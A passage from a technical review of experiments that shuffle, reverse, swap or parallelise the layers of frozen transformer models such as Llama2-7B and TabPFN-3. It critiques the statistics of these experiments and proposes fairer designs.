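Such an order is easy to draw by inserting the items one at a time, as in the variance calculation above, but with unequal probabilities. Placing an item one position further forward adds one inversion and multiplies the probability by e^(−θ). *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) generates artificial rankings from the model this way.

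No published experiment appears to have applied the Mallows model to the layers of a network, though it would suit the purpose well. If damage grows with the number of inversions, scores should fall steadily as θ goes from large positive values to large negative ones. If damage depends mainly on the size of the jumps, scores should be worst near θ = 0 and recover as the order approaches the reversal. Sun and colleagues' curves fit the steady decline better, while the models for tabular data, in which reversal reduced accuracy less than shuffling, fit the recovery. But random and reversed orders provide only two points on a curve, which are too few to show its shape.

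Mayer Martins and colleagues ran this experiment on word order. They trained small language models from scratch on ten European languages, after rearranging the words of every sentence with orders drawn from the Mallows model. They used the same rearrangement for all sentences of the same length. The models' average loss rose most when θ was near 0, and reversed text was almost as easy to learn as the original. The difference in loss between θ and −θ was about 6 percent of the rise caused by complete shuffling. For word order, keeping neighbours together mattered far more than keeping their direction. But these models learned the new order during training, whereas a frozen network has to run its layers in an order it never encountered, so the result for layers could easily be different.

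## Does reversal do more damage than shuffling in every model?

Reversal does not always do more damage than shuffling. It did more damage in both of the main models that Sun and colleagues tested, and they say their results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B support their conclusions. But in *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong and colleagues found that shuffling did more damage in TabPFN-3, a transformer for tabular data. The two studies differ in many ways, so the conflict could come from the models, the tasks or how each team ran its test.

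### A transformer for tables

TabPFN-3 takes in a table with labels for some rows and predicts the labels of the others. For example, each row might describe a loan applicant, with a label for whether the applicant repaid. The model infers the task from the labelled rows without updating its weights, which is called in-context learning.

TabPFN-3 has 53 million weights. Its first three layers process the values in each column, the next three combine each row into a single vector of 512 numbers, and 24 in-context-learning layers then pass information between the rows. To predict a label, a final step compares the unlabelled row with the labelled ones and scores each class by how much attention the rows in that class receive.

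Gong and colleagues froze the model and reordered the 24 layers of the third stage. They write of shuffling or reversing "the learned sequence" and mention no layers that kept their places, so the first and last of the 24 apparently moved too. They ran each version on 60 classification datasets:

| Order of the 24 layers | Mean accuracy | Loss | Datasets where the trained order was more accurate | Late compression |
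|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.806 | | | 1.935 |
| Shuffled | 0.650 | 0.156 | 58 of 60 | 1.053 |
| Reversed | 0.682 | 0.124 | 56 of 60 | 1.012 |

Reversal cost about four-fifths as much accuracy as shuffling.

In the intact model, the residual stream vectors for the unlabelled rows spread out over more directions as they pass through the stack, then contract sharply in the last few layers. Gong and colleagues measure the spread as the smallest number of directions that account for 90 percent of the variance. Late compression is the largest spread at any depth divided by the spread after the final layer, so a value of 1 means that the vectors never contract. Both reorderings almost eliminated late compression, and reversal reduced it slightly more than shuffling did.

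Layer position alone may explain that. If the last few layers contract the vectors, reversal runs them first and runs the layers that spread the vectors out last, whereas a random order will occasionally leave a contracting layer near the end. Compression is also a doubtful measure of damage. When Gong and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of each layer of the intact model, accuracy rose by only 0.45 percentage points over the layers where the contraction happens, and the confidence interval included zero.

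Running the layers in the wrong order greatly reduced accuracy. On 72 datasets from a public collection, the intact model scored 87.4 percent, and its prediction after only three of the 24 layers scored 80.4 percent. Leaving out the last 21 layers therefore lowered accuracy by 7 points, while running all 24 in the wrong order lowered it by 12 to 16 points on the 60 datasets. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the misplaced layers did more harm than good. In Llama2-7B, by contrast, misplaced layers still helped, since shuffling and reversing them both did better than skipping them.

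### How reliable is the ranking in TabPFN-3?

The accuracy gap between the shuffled and reversed versions is 3.2 points, but three features of the experiment make it hard to tell how much of that gap is due to chance.

Gong and colleagues describe the shuffled version as "a shuffled ordering" and don't say how many orders they drew. If they drew one order and used it for every dataset, the 60 datasets are 60 tests of a single reordered model. The results would then be reliable evidence that this particular order does worse than the reversal, but not that random orders usually do. If accuracy varied across random orders with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average random order did exactly as well as the reversal, a single draw would still fall at least 3.2 points below the reversal about a quarter of the time.

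The significance tests don't show whether reversal does more damage than shuffling either, because they compare each reordering only with the trained order. The printed p-values also don't fit the stated number of datasets. They come from paired Wilcoxon tests, which rank the differences between two conditions by size and test whether they tend to go in one direction. Late compression was higher in the trained order on all 60 datasets, and with the usual approximation, 60 pairs that all differ in the same direction give a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹². The printed values are about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is what 30 such pairs would give. The means may still be correct, but the evidence may come from fewer independent datasets than the counts suggest.

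Finally, the accuracies are not adjusted for guessing, which can change the ranking. Suppose one dataset has two equally common classes and another has ten. A shuffled model scores 70 and 50 percent on them, and a reversed model scores 64 and 57 percent. The reversed model has the higher average, 60.5 percent against 60. But if the scores are rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the shuffled model has the higher average, 0.42 against 0.40. Gong and colleagues already use this scaling to rate how hard each dataset is, so they could easily apply it to the reordered models.

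### Newer language models

No study since 2025 appears to have tested both shuffling and reversal on a newer language model, although one may exist. Two studies each cover only half of the comparison.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tests reversal in language models that start training with few layers and gain more as training proceeds. The researchers reversed four consecutive layers at a time in models with 1.7 billion weights, and measured the effect on LAMBADA and on a test of variable assignment. They compared models grown in two ways with a baseline of ordinary depth. In grown models with 360 million weights, the position of the four layers relative to the boundaries between groups of layers affected the damage from reversal more than it did in the baseline. How a model is trained can therefore affect how well it tolerates reversal, even when the finished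 architecture is the same. Testing random orders as well would take little extra compute, because each span has only four layers.

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues shuffled every contiguous span of layers in Llama2-7B. They drew a new random order for each batch of text, so each result averages over many orders. The intact model had a perplexity of 6.2 on a sample of web and other text. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it to 9.1, an increase of about 0.38 in the average loss per token. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 16 percent to 11 percent. Shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more damage.

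Calvo González and colleagues used the same model as Sun and colleagues and did not test reversal. They did run layers in parallel, but they added up the layers' contributions at full strength, whereas Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs and so weakened each layer's contribution. Running layers 17 to 27 this way raised perplexity to 9.3, nearly the same as shuffling a span of the same length. The parallel version may therefore have ranked poorly in Sun and colleagues' work more because of the averaging than because of the loss of order.

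### What could explain the opposite results

| | Llama2-7B | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers reordered | A span around the centre, of varying width | All 24 in-context-learning layers, as described |
| Random orders | Ten for each width | "A shuffled ordering" |
| Weights | 7 billion | 53 million |
| Each vector stands for | A word or piece of a word | A row of a table |
| Task | Five language tests | Classifying rows |
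| Order with the smaller loss | Random | Reversed |

The difference in the range of layers reordered may matter most. In the in-context-learning layers of TabPFN-3, the vectors change a lot from layer to layer up to about layer 9, change little until about layer 17, and change quickly again near the output. Reversing the whole stack always displaces the layers at both ends, and a random order of the 24 layers leaves the first in place only one time in 24. The resulting damage could easily outweigh any difference that comes from the middle. Reordering only layers 9 to 17 would test this explanation. If reversal still did better than shuffling there, the range of layers reordered could not be the reason.

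The number of random orders also matters. If the TabPFN-3 result came from a single unlucky shuffle, the conflict could disappear with more shuffles, even if the models don't differ.

The last two differences, architecture and task, are harder to separate, because a model for tables and a model for text differ in both. Llama2-7B passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and it has to predict a token out of tens of thousands. TabPFN-3 passes information from labelled rows to unlabelled ones, and it chooses among a few classes. Much of the information it needs to classify a row is available after three layers. If several table models showed the same ranking and several text models showed the opposite one, we would still not know whether the architecture or the task was responsible. Training two otherwise identical transformers, one on text and one on tables, would be more informative.

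### What a fair comparison needs

Shuffling and reversal should use the same span of layers, leaving out the layers at the ends, which experimenters need to identify separately for each model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested repeating or skipping every contiguous run of layers in a 36-layer model, and accuracy collapsed whenever a run mixed layers from before and after layer 6. Sun and colleagues counted only two beginning layers in Llama2-7B, and using that number for the 36-layer model would have put several sensitive layers into the span. The boundary at layer 6 comes from one model and one benchmark, so it isn't a rule for other models.

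An even better design would test every span, as Calvo González and colleagues did for shuffling. Llama2-7B has 496 contiguous spans of two or more layers, and each has one reversal, so testing them all would take 496 runs. Subtracting the shuffling results from the reversal results would show where in the stack each order does more damage, and whether that changes as the span widens or includes the first or last layers.

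The number of random orders tested limits how strong a conclusion the comparison can support. If reversal were just another random order, it would still score lower than all ten random orders about one time in 11, so that result would be only moderate evidence that reversal is special. The chance falls to 5 percent with 19 random orders and 1 percent with 99. The comparison also requires each random order's score, or at least the spread of scores, not just the mean.

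The way an experiment summarises its runs can also make one operation look more harmful than another. Garcia scores a replacement by running it in both directions, with layer i's weights in place of layer j's and then j's in place of i's, and keeping the worse result. His score for exchanging two layers comes from a single run. The worse of two runs tends to show more damage than a single run, so replacement would look somewhat more harmful even if the two operations did equal damage on average. Comparing one reversal with the worst of many random orders would bias the comparison against shuffling in the same way.

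Some models need extra care because their layers are not all of the same kind. Google's Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. Reversing a span of these layers preserves the alternation, but shuffling a span of 20 leaves, on average, only about 53 percent of neighbouring pairs with layers of different kinds. Shuffling might then do more damage than reversal simply because it puts several short-range layers in a row.

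A fairer version would draw only random orders that keep the alternation, so that each layer could move only to a position previously held by a layer of its own kind. A span of 11 layers, six of one kind and five of the other, still has 6! × 5! = 86,400 such orders. An odd number of layers is better because the pattern of kinds is then the same in both directions, which makes the reversal one of the permitted orders. The permitted orders also have an average Kendall tau of 0, as ordinary random orders do, because the reverse of each one is also permitted.

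### Scoring answers by likelihood and by generation

Two common ways to score a language model on a test are likelihood scoring and generation. In likelihood scoring, the experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. In generation, the model writes its own answer and the experimenter checks it. A damaged model can do much better under likelihood scoring. Suppose an intact model gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and A is correct. After reordering its layers, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other 93 percent goes to unrelated tokens. Likelihood scoring still marks the model correct because A has the highest probability of the four, but if the model had to write the answer, it would almost certainly write something else.

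Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found this gap when they removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, in three ways. Two scored likelihoods, and the third had the model write its answer. With likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also reduced accuracy substantially. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the scoring method. Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scores substantially underestimate how fragile compressed models are.

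The effects were even larger in mathematics. When Qwen3-8B wrote out solutions to GSM8K problems, removing a single layer such as 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) sharply reduced accuracy, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. On HellaSwag, removing middle and late layers from Llama-3.1-8B made almost no difference to likelihood scores, and sometimes improved them slightly. These results come from different models and tests, so they don't isolate the effect of the scoring method as cleanly as the MMLU results do.

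Song and colleagues show that the choice of scoring method can determine whether damage to the middle layers, the ones that reordering experiments move, is visible. They removed layers and did not reorder them, so their work does not show that generation would widen the gap between shuffling and reversal. Of the five tests that Sun and colleagues gave Llama2-7B, only GSM8K requires a written solution, so the scoring method may account for part of the steep decline on that test. An experimenter could check this by scoring the same math problems in two ways, first by having the reordered model write a solution and then by measuring the probability it assigns to a correct solution written in advance.

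TabPFN-3 doesn't generate an answer but gives each class a probability in a single pass, so its accuracy resembles a likelihood score, where the model only has to rank the right option highest. The probabilities would be a finer measure. When Gong and colleagues compared the intact model's predictions after layer 13 with those after layer 23, the later predictions were more accurate on 54 of 60 datasets, but the loss, which depends on the probability given to the correct class, improved on 58. They report only accuracy for the reordered models, so two orders with similar accuracy could differ in how confident the model is in its wrong answers.

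## How far can a layer be moved before the model suffers?

Shuffling or reversing a wide span moves many layers at once, so we can't tell from the total damage how much each move contributes. Smaller changes are easier to interpret. The smallest is swapping two adjacent layers, which reverses the order of only one pair. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so the other 495 still run in the trained order.

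### Swapping neighbours

Lad and colleagues swapped every pair of neighbouring layers, one pair at a time, in eight language models (four Pythia and four GPT-2) with 12 to 48 layers. They ran each altered model on a million tokens of varied text. In separate runs, they deleted one layer at a time.

The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions for the next token when one layer was deleted or two were swapped. Some of the changed predictions may reflect trivial differences, since a tiny disturbance can reorder two tokens that were almost equally likely. The figures for swaps alone are probably towards the upper end of that range, because in the middle of the stack swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

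Lad and colleagues matched each swap to a deletion, which makes the comparison more informative than it first appears. If a swap gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the matching deletion gives 1, 2, 4, 5. Layer 4 receives exactly the same input in both runs, namely the output of layer 2. Write x for that input, f for layer 3 and g for layer 4. Layer 5 then receives

- x + g(x) after the deletion
- x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) after the swap.

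The only difference is layer 3's contribution, made one place late, so that contribution must have been useful on balance. Lad and colleagues take the result as a sign that some of the model's operations commute, meaning they give the same output in either order, though they say this needs further experiments. The result alone doesn't show that the operations commute, because a layer that ran late and made only half its usual contribution would still be better than no layer.

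They also looked at what a moved layer adds to the residual stream, using Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, which have similar numbers of weights. For each swap, they compared the moved layer's output with its own output in the intact model and with the output of the layer it replaced. Layers generally produced much the same output after the move, except for feed-forward sublayers in the first half of the stack. When one of these ran one position early, its output was more like that of the layer it replaced than its own usual output.

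A layer can therefore survive a swap in two ways. It may write the same thing wherever it runs, as layer C does in the toy example, or it may adapt to its input and do roughly what the new position requires. In the second half of both models, the feed-forward sublayers fit the first description. They kept their own outputs, which were nearly unrelated to their neighbours' outputs. The attention sublayers there became more sensitive to their position in Pythia and more alike in GPT-2. All of these comparisons involve moves of one place, and a layer that writes the same thing one place away may not do so ten places away.

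Swapping the first two layers was catastrophic in every model, as was deleting the first. The altered models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong answer. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. After the swap, the second layer receives vectors that have not been through the first. Swapping the last two layers was just as bad in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The contrast between the ends and the middle is part of the evidence for the four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues propose.

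### Exchanging layers that are further apart

Garcia also exchanges layers that are not neighbours. Exchanging two layers that are d places apart inverts 2d − 1 pairs, because the two layers change order with each other and with each of the d − 1 layers between them. Exchanging neighbours therefore inverts one pair, and exchanging layers three places apart inverts five.

Swapping two layers that are one or two places apart is the same as reversing the whole span from one to the other. For example, swapping layers 1 and 3 gives 3, 2, 1. The two operations differ when the layers are three or more places apart. Swapping layers 1 and 4 gives 4, 2, 3, 1, which keeps layers 2 and 3 in their trained order, whereas a reversal would also swap those two.

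Garcia's most useful data on distance come from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model from Alibaba. He exchanged each of the 102 pairs of layers up to three places apart and measured the KL divergence from the intact model on 500 prompts of 128 tokens each. He reports a divergence below 0.10 for 18 of the 102 pairs, and also for 18 of the 35 neighbouring pairs. If both counts are right, none of the 67 wider pairs stayed below that threshold. All 18 pairs lie between layers 15 and 30 (Garcia counts from 0). Exchanging layers 25 and 26 had the smallest effect, with a divergence of 0.056.

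These counts show that distance matters, but not how quickly the damage grows, since a pair at 0.11 and a pair at 2 both miss the threshold. Garcia summarises the trend by dividing the damage from exchanging two layers by the damage from copying one over the other. In Qwen3-8B the average ratio rises from 0.37 for neighbours to 0.79 at two places and 0.96 at three. Another table in the same paper gives a rise from 0.49 to 0.98. The damage from copying may also change with distance, so the ratio doesn't directly measure the damage from exchanging layers. If copying does at least as much damage at three places as at one, the damage from exchanging layers at least roughly doubles over that distance.

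There are two possible reasons for the growth. A layer might need input from roughly its own depth, so that a longer move gives it less familiar material. Or the damage might simply follow the number of inversions, which rises from one to five. An exchange can't separate these explanations, because it changes both quantities at once. An experimenter could separate them by comparing two orders of eight layers:

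- 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8, where layer 1 moves four places
- 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, where four separate pairs of neighbours swap.

Each order has four inversions and a total displacement of eight places. If the first order did clearly more damage, and the difference held at other depths, long moves would be harmful in themselves.

### Differences between models

Garcia's figures for exchanged layers vary a great deal between models:

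| Model | Pairs exchanged | Prompt length | Lowest KL divergence | Pairs below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31, all neighbours | 64 tokens | 0.001 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66, up to three places apart | 128 tokens | 0.023 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102, up to three places apart | 128 tokens | 0.056 | 18 |

The last column doesn't compare the models fairly, because the Llama row contains only neighbours and the other two rows contain wider pairs. Even among neighbours, though, Llama-3.1-8B did far better than Qwen3-8B, where only about half of the pairs were below 0.10.

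Part of that difference comes from the prompts. In an earlier run on Qwen3-8B, with fewer prompts of half the length, the best pair had a divergence of 0.018 instead of 0.056. The Llama run also used the shorter prompts. But 0.018 is 18 times the lowest Llama figure, so the prompts probably don't explain the whole difference.

The Llama figures need checking for another reason. A model with 32 layers has 31 neighbouring pairs, so the 31 pairs below 0.10 must include the first two layers. Lad and colleagues found that swapping those two layers was catastrophic in every model they tested. Llama-3.1-8B could be an exception, but Sun and colleagues found that skipping an early layer was catastrophic in Llama2-7B, which has a similar design. Garcia also reports 26 Llama pairs below 0.05 in one place and 31 in another.

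Small models that he trained from scratch were much less tolerant. Two models, each with 16 layers and 152 million weights, differed only in how they represent a token's position. Their average divergences were 3.42 and 2.10 when he exchanged layers up to four places apart. A few very bad pairs may account for much of these averages, but with divergences this large, the output has little in common with the intact model's. Layers of the form x + f(x) are evidently not enough to make a transformer tolerate exchanges.

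### Shuffling every span of Llama2-7B

A single exchange disturbs few pairs of layers, so Calvo González and colleagues went further and shuffled every contiguous span of Llama2-7B. In their heatmap, the row is the first layer of the span, the column is the last, and the colour shows the perplexity. A span of one layer has nothing to shuffle, so the cells on the diagonal show the intact model's perplexity of 6.2. Cells farther from the diagonal represent wider spans, and the corner cell represents a shuffle of all 32 layers.

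Perplexity stays close to the diagonal value in a large region of the heatmap, made up of spans that exclude the early layers and the last two. For example, shuffling layers 15 to 25 gives a perplexity of 9.1. Calvo González and colleagues count ten layers in that span, but there are eleven if both ends are included. A random order of eleven layers inverts 27.5 pairs on average, so the increase of 0.38 in the average loss is about 0.014 per inversion.

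The cells next to the diagonal underestimate the damage from reordering, because random orders of very short spans often match the original order. With two layers this happens half of the time, so doubling the increase in average loss makes the two-layer cells comparable with the swaps of Lad and colleagues.

Calvo González and colleagues made similar heatmaps for other operations. They could delete only a few consecutive layers before perplexity rose significantly, and merging the layers into one by averaging their weights gave almost the same result. They think shuffling succeeds because several consecutive layers work at the same level of abstraction. In their view, this contradicts the belief that each layer builds more complex features from those the previous layer found.

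### Does local order matter less than global order?

Calvo González and colleagues then assume that local order matters less than global order, so that shuffling neighbouring layers is less risky than shuffling layers further apart. Their evidence comes from running consecutive pairs of layers in parallel, not from reordering layers. Layers 4 and 5 receive the same input, and the model adds both contributions to the stream. The same happens with each pair up to layers 28 and 29. Perplexity rose only to 9.1, although the change affected 26 of the 32 layers.

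To compare this with their other runs, call two layers linked if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote, as it could in training. Running two layers in parallel breaks the link between them. Running eleven layers in parallel breaks all 55 links, and a random order of eleven layers breaks 27.5 on average. The perplexities then give:

| Change to Llama2-7B | Layers affected | Links broken | Increase in average loss | Increase per layer | Increase per link |
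|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 26 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Layers 15 to 25 shuffled | 11 | 27.5 | 0.38 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 11 | 55 | 0.41 | 0.037 | 0.007 |

Whether local order matters less depends on whether harm is measured per layer or per link. Disturbing only local order does less than half as much harm per layer as running the whole block in parallel. Calvo González and colleagues care about this measure because they want to run as many layers as possible in parallel to save time. They also found that groups of three layers did less well than pairs. Measured per link, however, local order matters more, because each broken link between neighbours did about four times as much harm as the average link in the fully parallel block, where most links join layers that are not neighbours.

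The comparison per link is rough. The pairs include the more sensitive layers near both ends of the stack, which inflates the loss increase measured for the pairs. Loss may also rise more slowly as more links break, which would make the average link in a heavily disturbed block look less important than it is. The figures support the claim that a model can tolerate losing one connection per layer pair over most of its depth, but not that the connection between two neighbours is less important than the connection between two distant layers.

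Shuffling broke half as many links as running the block fully in parallel but hurt the model nearly as much, possibly because a shuffle also creates links that never existed in training. Some layers now receive the output of layers that used to come after them, and this unfamiliar input might do damage of its own. The two spans do not cover exactly the same layers, though, which could also explain the result.

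A parallel run also can't show whether the order of two layers matters. Suppose one layer doubles a number in the stream and another triples it. Either order multiplies the number by 6. In parallel, each layer receives the original number, so the first adds one copy of it, the second adds two, and the result is only 4 times the original. The layers commute, yet whichever runs second depends on the first one's output. A parallel run measures whether the second layer depends on the first, while an adjacent swap measures whether their order matters.

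### Moving blocks of layers together

Moving several consecutive layers as a block also separates local from global order, because it keeps the order inside the block. *SkipPipe* (Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy, 2025) did this while training a language model. To speed up training on several machines, each holding one block, it sent some batches of data through the blocks out of order whenever a machine would otherwise be idle.

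To find out how much disorder was acceptable, they trained a small Llama-type model with 30 million weights on simple children's stories. They divided its 12 layers into six blocks of two. Swapping two adjacent blocks had a negligible effect on the loss, but swapping several blocks or non-adjacent ones did more damage. They therefore allow at most one swap of adjacent blocks per batch.

If the two blocks are layers 3 and 4 and layers 5 and 6, the swapped order is 5, 6, 3, 4. Each layer moves two places and four of the six pairs are inverted, so this disturbs the order more than a single adjacent swap. But the weights adjusted to the new order during training, so the result is weak evidence about how much reordering a finished model can tolerate. Blagoev and colleagues measured validation loss on the whole model, and their curves therefore show how well it learned despite the swaps. Still,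 their ranking agrees with Garcia's results for trained models, where distant exchanges also did more harm than exchanges of neighbours.

Block swaps would be more informative in a frozen model, and they work with blocks of any size. Take eight middle layers and two blocks of four:

| Order | Inversions (of 28) | Total displacement | Steps that match training (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks swapped: 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 | 32 | 6 |
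| Each block reversed in place: 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Full reversal: 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 28 | 32 | 0 |

Swapping the two blocks and then reversing each one gives the full reversal, and the 16 inversions from the swap plus the 12 from the reversals make up its 28. The swap alone moves the layers as far in total as the full reversal does, but keeps the order within each block. Reversing the layers within each block leaves the blocks themselves in sequence.

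None of the experiments with swaps, exchanges, shuffled spans or blocks tested a full reversal of more than three layers as a separate condition, so they don't directly show why reversing a wide span damaged Llama2-7B more than shuffling it did. Running a frozen model with the span fully reversed, with each block reversed in place, and with the blocks swapped but their internal order kept would narrow down the answer. If local order matters little, reversing each block in place should do little damage, and swapping the blocks should do nearly as much as the full reversal. If each layer depends mainly on the few layers before it, swapping the blocks should do less damage than reversing them in place, because only the first layers of each block would then run without their usual predecessors.

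## Is there a direction to the computation through depth, and where does it come from?

Reversing the middle layers differs from shuffling them at random only if the layers normally work in a particular sequence. Two groups of researchers have found signs of such a sequence in language models, with the main change near the middle of the stack.

### Four stages from token to prediction

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages:

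| Stage | Proposed work | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Swapping or deleting layers is catastrophic, and attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds a representation of meaning from the context | Simple classifiers extract more and more information from the stream, but the next-token prediction barely improves |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that representation into candidates for the next token | Feed-forward sublayers contribute more, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
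| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the model is again sensitive to swapping and deletion |

One attention component in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B illustrates the first stage. When a word spans four tokens, this component makes the last token attend most strongly to the first.

Much of the evidence for the two middle stages comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there, to get an early prediction. In the first half of the layers, these early predictions hardly get closer to the final one. From about the midpoint, their KL divergence from the final prediction falls steeply.

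The neurons that promote particular tokens also appear around the midpoint. A neuron in a feed-forward sublayer always writes along the same direction in the stream, so its weights show which tokens it makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Across 11 models, prediction neurons were most common at about 85 percent of the depth, after which suppression neurons overtook them. Lad and colleagues call the third stage ensembling because many neurons contribute to each prediction. They found that groups of neurons predicted whether the next token would be "-ing" better than any single neuron did. Losing one member of such a group should do little harm, which would help explain why the middle of the stack tolerates changes so well.

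However, only the first and last stages are marked by sensitivity to swapping. The evidence for the middle two comes from what the layers do in their trained positions, so it doesn't show whether they could do the same in another order. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and particular kinds of token may follow a different path.

### What later layers take from earlier ones

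Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers depend on earlier ones. They mostly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem through the intact model and recorded what every layer added to the stream. Then they skipped one layer, s, ran the problem again, and compared what each later layer added in the two runs:

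relative change = ‖d − d′‖ / ‖d‖

Here d is the later layer's contribution in the intact model, d′ is its contribution without layer s, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that the later layer adds the same thing without layer s, and a value of 1 means that the difference is as large as the original contribution. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems, so a low value is good evidence that the later layer does not rely on layer s, at least for these problems, while a high value may come from a single token.

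Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it changed the model's final prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. The second-half layers therefore seem to do important work while depending little on each other.

In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for the tokens up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on its own results, while the second half uses what is already in the residual stream to refine the probabilities for the next token. They also found no sign that harder mathematics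 problems, or questions with more steps, shift work to later layers.

If they are right, the order of the second-half layers should matter little. Garcia's swaps of neighbouring layers fit this, since the least harmful swap was in the second half of the stack in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B. But skipping a layer tests only how it affects later layers. Swapping two layers also feeds the later one's output to the earlier one, which never happened in training, and the skipping experiment doesn't show how the earlier layer would respond.

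Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct links between layers by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and leaving everything else intact. They found a scattering of strongly linked pairs, not always close together. Reordering a span of layers can reverse such a link only if the span contains both layers, so long links may be one reason damage grows as the span widens.

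### Where the two accounts disagree

In both accounts, the model begins to settle on a prediction around the midpoint, and the ensemble idea fits the finding that later layers depend little on each other. The accounts differ on which half removes information from the stream. Lad and colleagues speculate that the first half builds up complex features and the second half can clear them. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's contribution with the direction of the stream. After the first few layers, contributions in the rest of the first half mostly pointed against the stream, which they interpret as erasing. From around the middle, layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

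The two findings are partly compatible. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a few tokens, while the comparison with the stream covers the whole vector, so a layer can strengthen the stream overall and still suppress some tokens. The two groups also studied different models, and Csordás and colleagues point out that their method can miss new features that a layer writes while it erases old ones. Neither measurement is enough to determine which half of the model erases more.

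The two groups also measured the size of the contributions differently. Lad and colleagues found that the absolute size of feed-forward outputs grows with depth and peaks in the final layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues found that the size of contributions relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle. These findings can both be true because the stream itself grows with depth. If a contribution grows from 10 to 15 while the stream grows from 20 to 100, the contribution falls from 50 percent to 15 percent of the stream.

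Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens falls gradually with depth, and took this as evidence of an early stage that joins neighbouring tokens. Csordás and colleagues object that later layers might simply attend to a broader set of tokens. They also describe the shift from attention to feed-forward sublayers as gradual rather than dramatic. Their own experiments are better evidence of how layers depend on each other, because they change the model and measure the consequences, but they reveal less about what each layer computes.

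### Is the direction visible in the weights?

A language model's weights contain some information about depth, as we can see from the prediction and suppression neurons. If the layers were shuffled, you could probably pick out many of the late ones from these neurons alone. Recovering the full order is harder. Park did it for the network in the Jane Street puzzle, but that network is not a transformer and is small, with 48 blocks, no attention, a stream of 48 numbers and about 450,000 weights.

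The puzzle had also split each block into two weight matrices, an input half and an output half. Park matched the halves using only their weights. For each of the 2,304 possible pairings, Park multiplied the two matrices and calculated how much of the product lay on its diagonal. True pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and false pairs scored at most 0.58.

As a first guess, Park ordered the reassembled blocks from the smallest update to the largest, because updates tend to grow with depth in trained networks. He then swapped each of the 1,128 pairs of blocks in this starting order and recorded how the error changed. He used the results to rank the blocks with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from contests between pairs. Finally, he corrected the remaining errors by swapping neighbouring blocks.

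| Stage | Mean squared error | Swaps kept so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by size of update | 0.0368 | |
| Ranked from pairwise exchanges | 0.0030 | 0 |
| First pass of neighbouring swaps | 0.0010 | 21 |
| Second pass | 0.00055 | 28 |
| Third pass | 0.00020 | 33 |
| Fourth pass | 0.00005 | 36 |
| Fifth pass | 0 | 37 |

Only the first row shows a direction visible in the blocks themselves, and even there Park had to run the data through each block to measure its updates. His other guess, based on the output weights, needed no data but had about twice the error. In every later stage, Park compared the reordered network's predictions with the original network's, so he did not recover the exact order from the weights alone. The ranking came close, since 37 swaps of neighbouring blocks were enough to reach the exact order. It therefore had at most 37 inversions and a Kendall tau of at least 0.93.

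The pairwise exchanges also gave consistent preferences about which block should come first. Three blocks form a cycle if A should come before B, B before C, and C before A, which no sequence can satisfy. Park found only 22 cycles among 17,296 possible triples, while preferences set by coin flips would give about 4,300. All 22 involved blocks less than 15 places apart, and the preferences in them were weak. Distant blocks in this network therefore seem to have a clear order, and nearby ones only a weak one. However, some of this consistency probably comes from the starting order. It was already close to the true order, so moving two distant blocks out of place would usually raise the error whatever the blocks contained.

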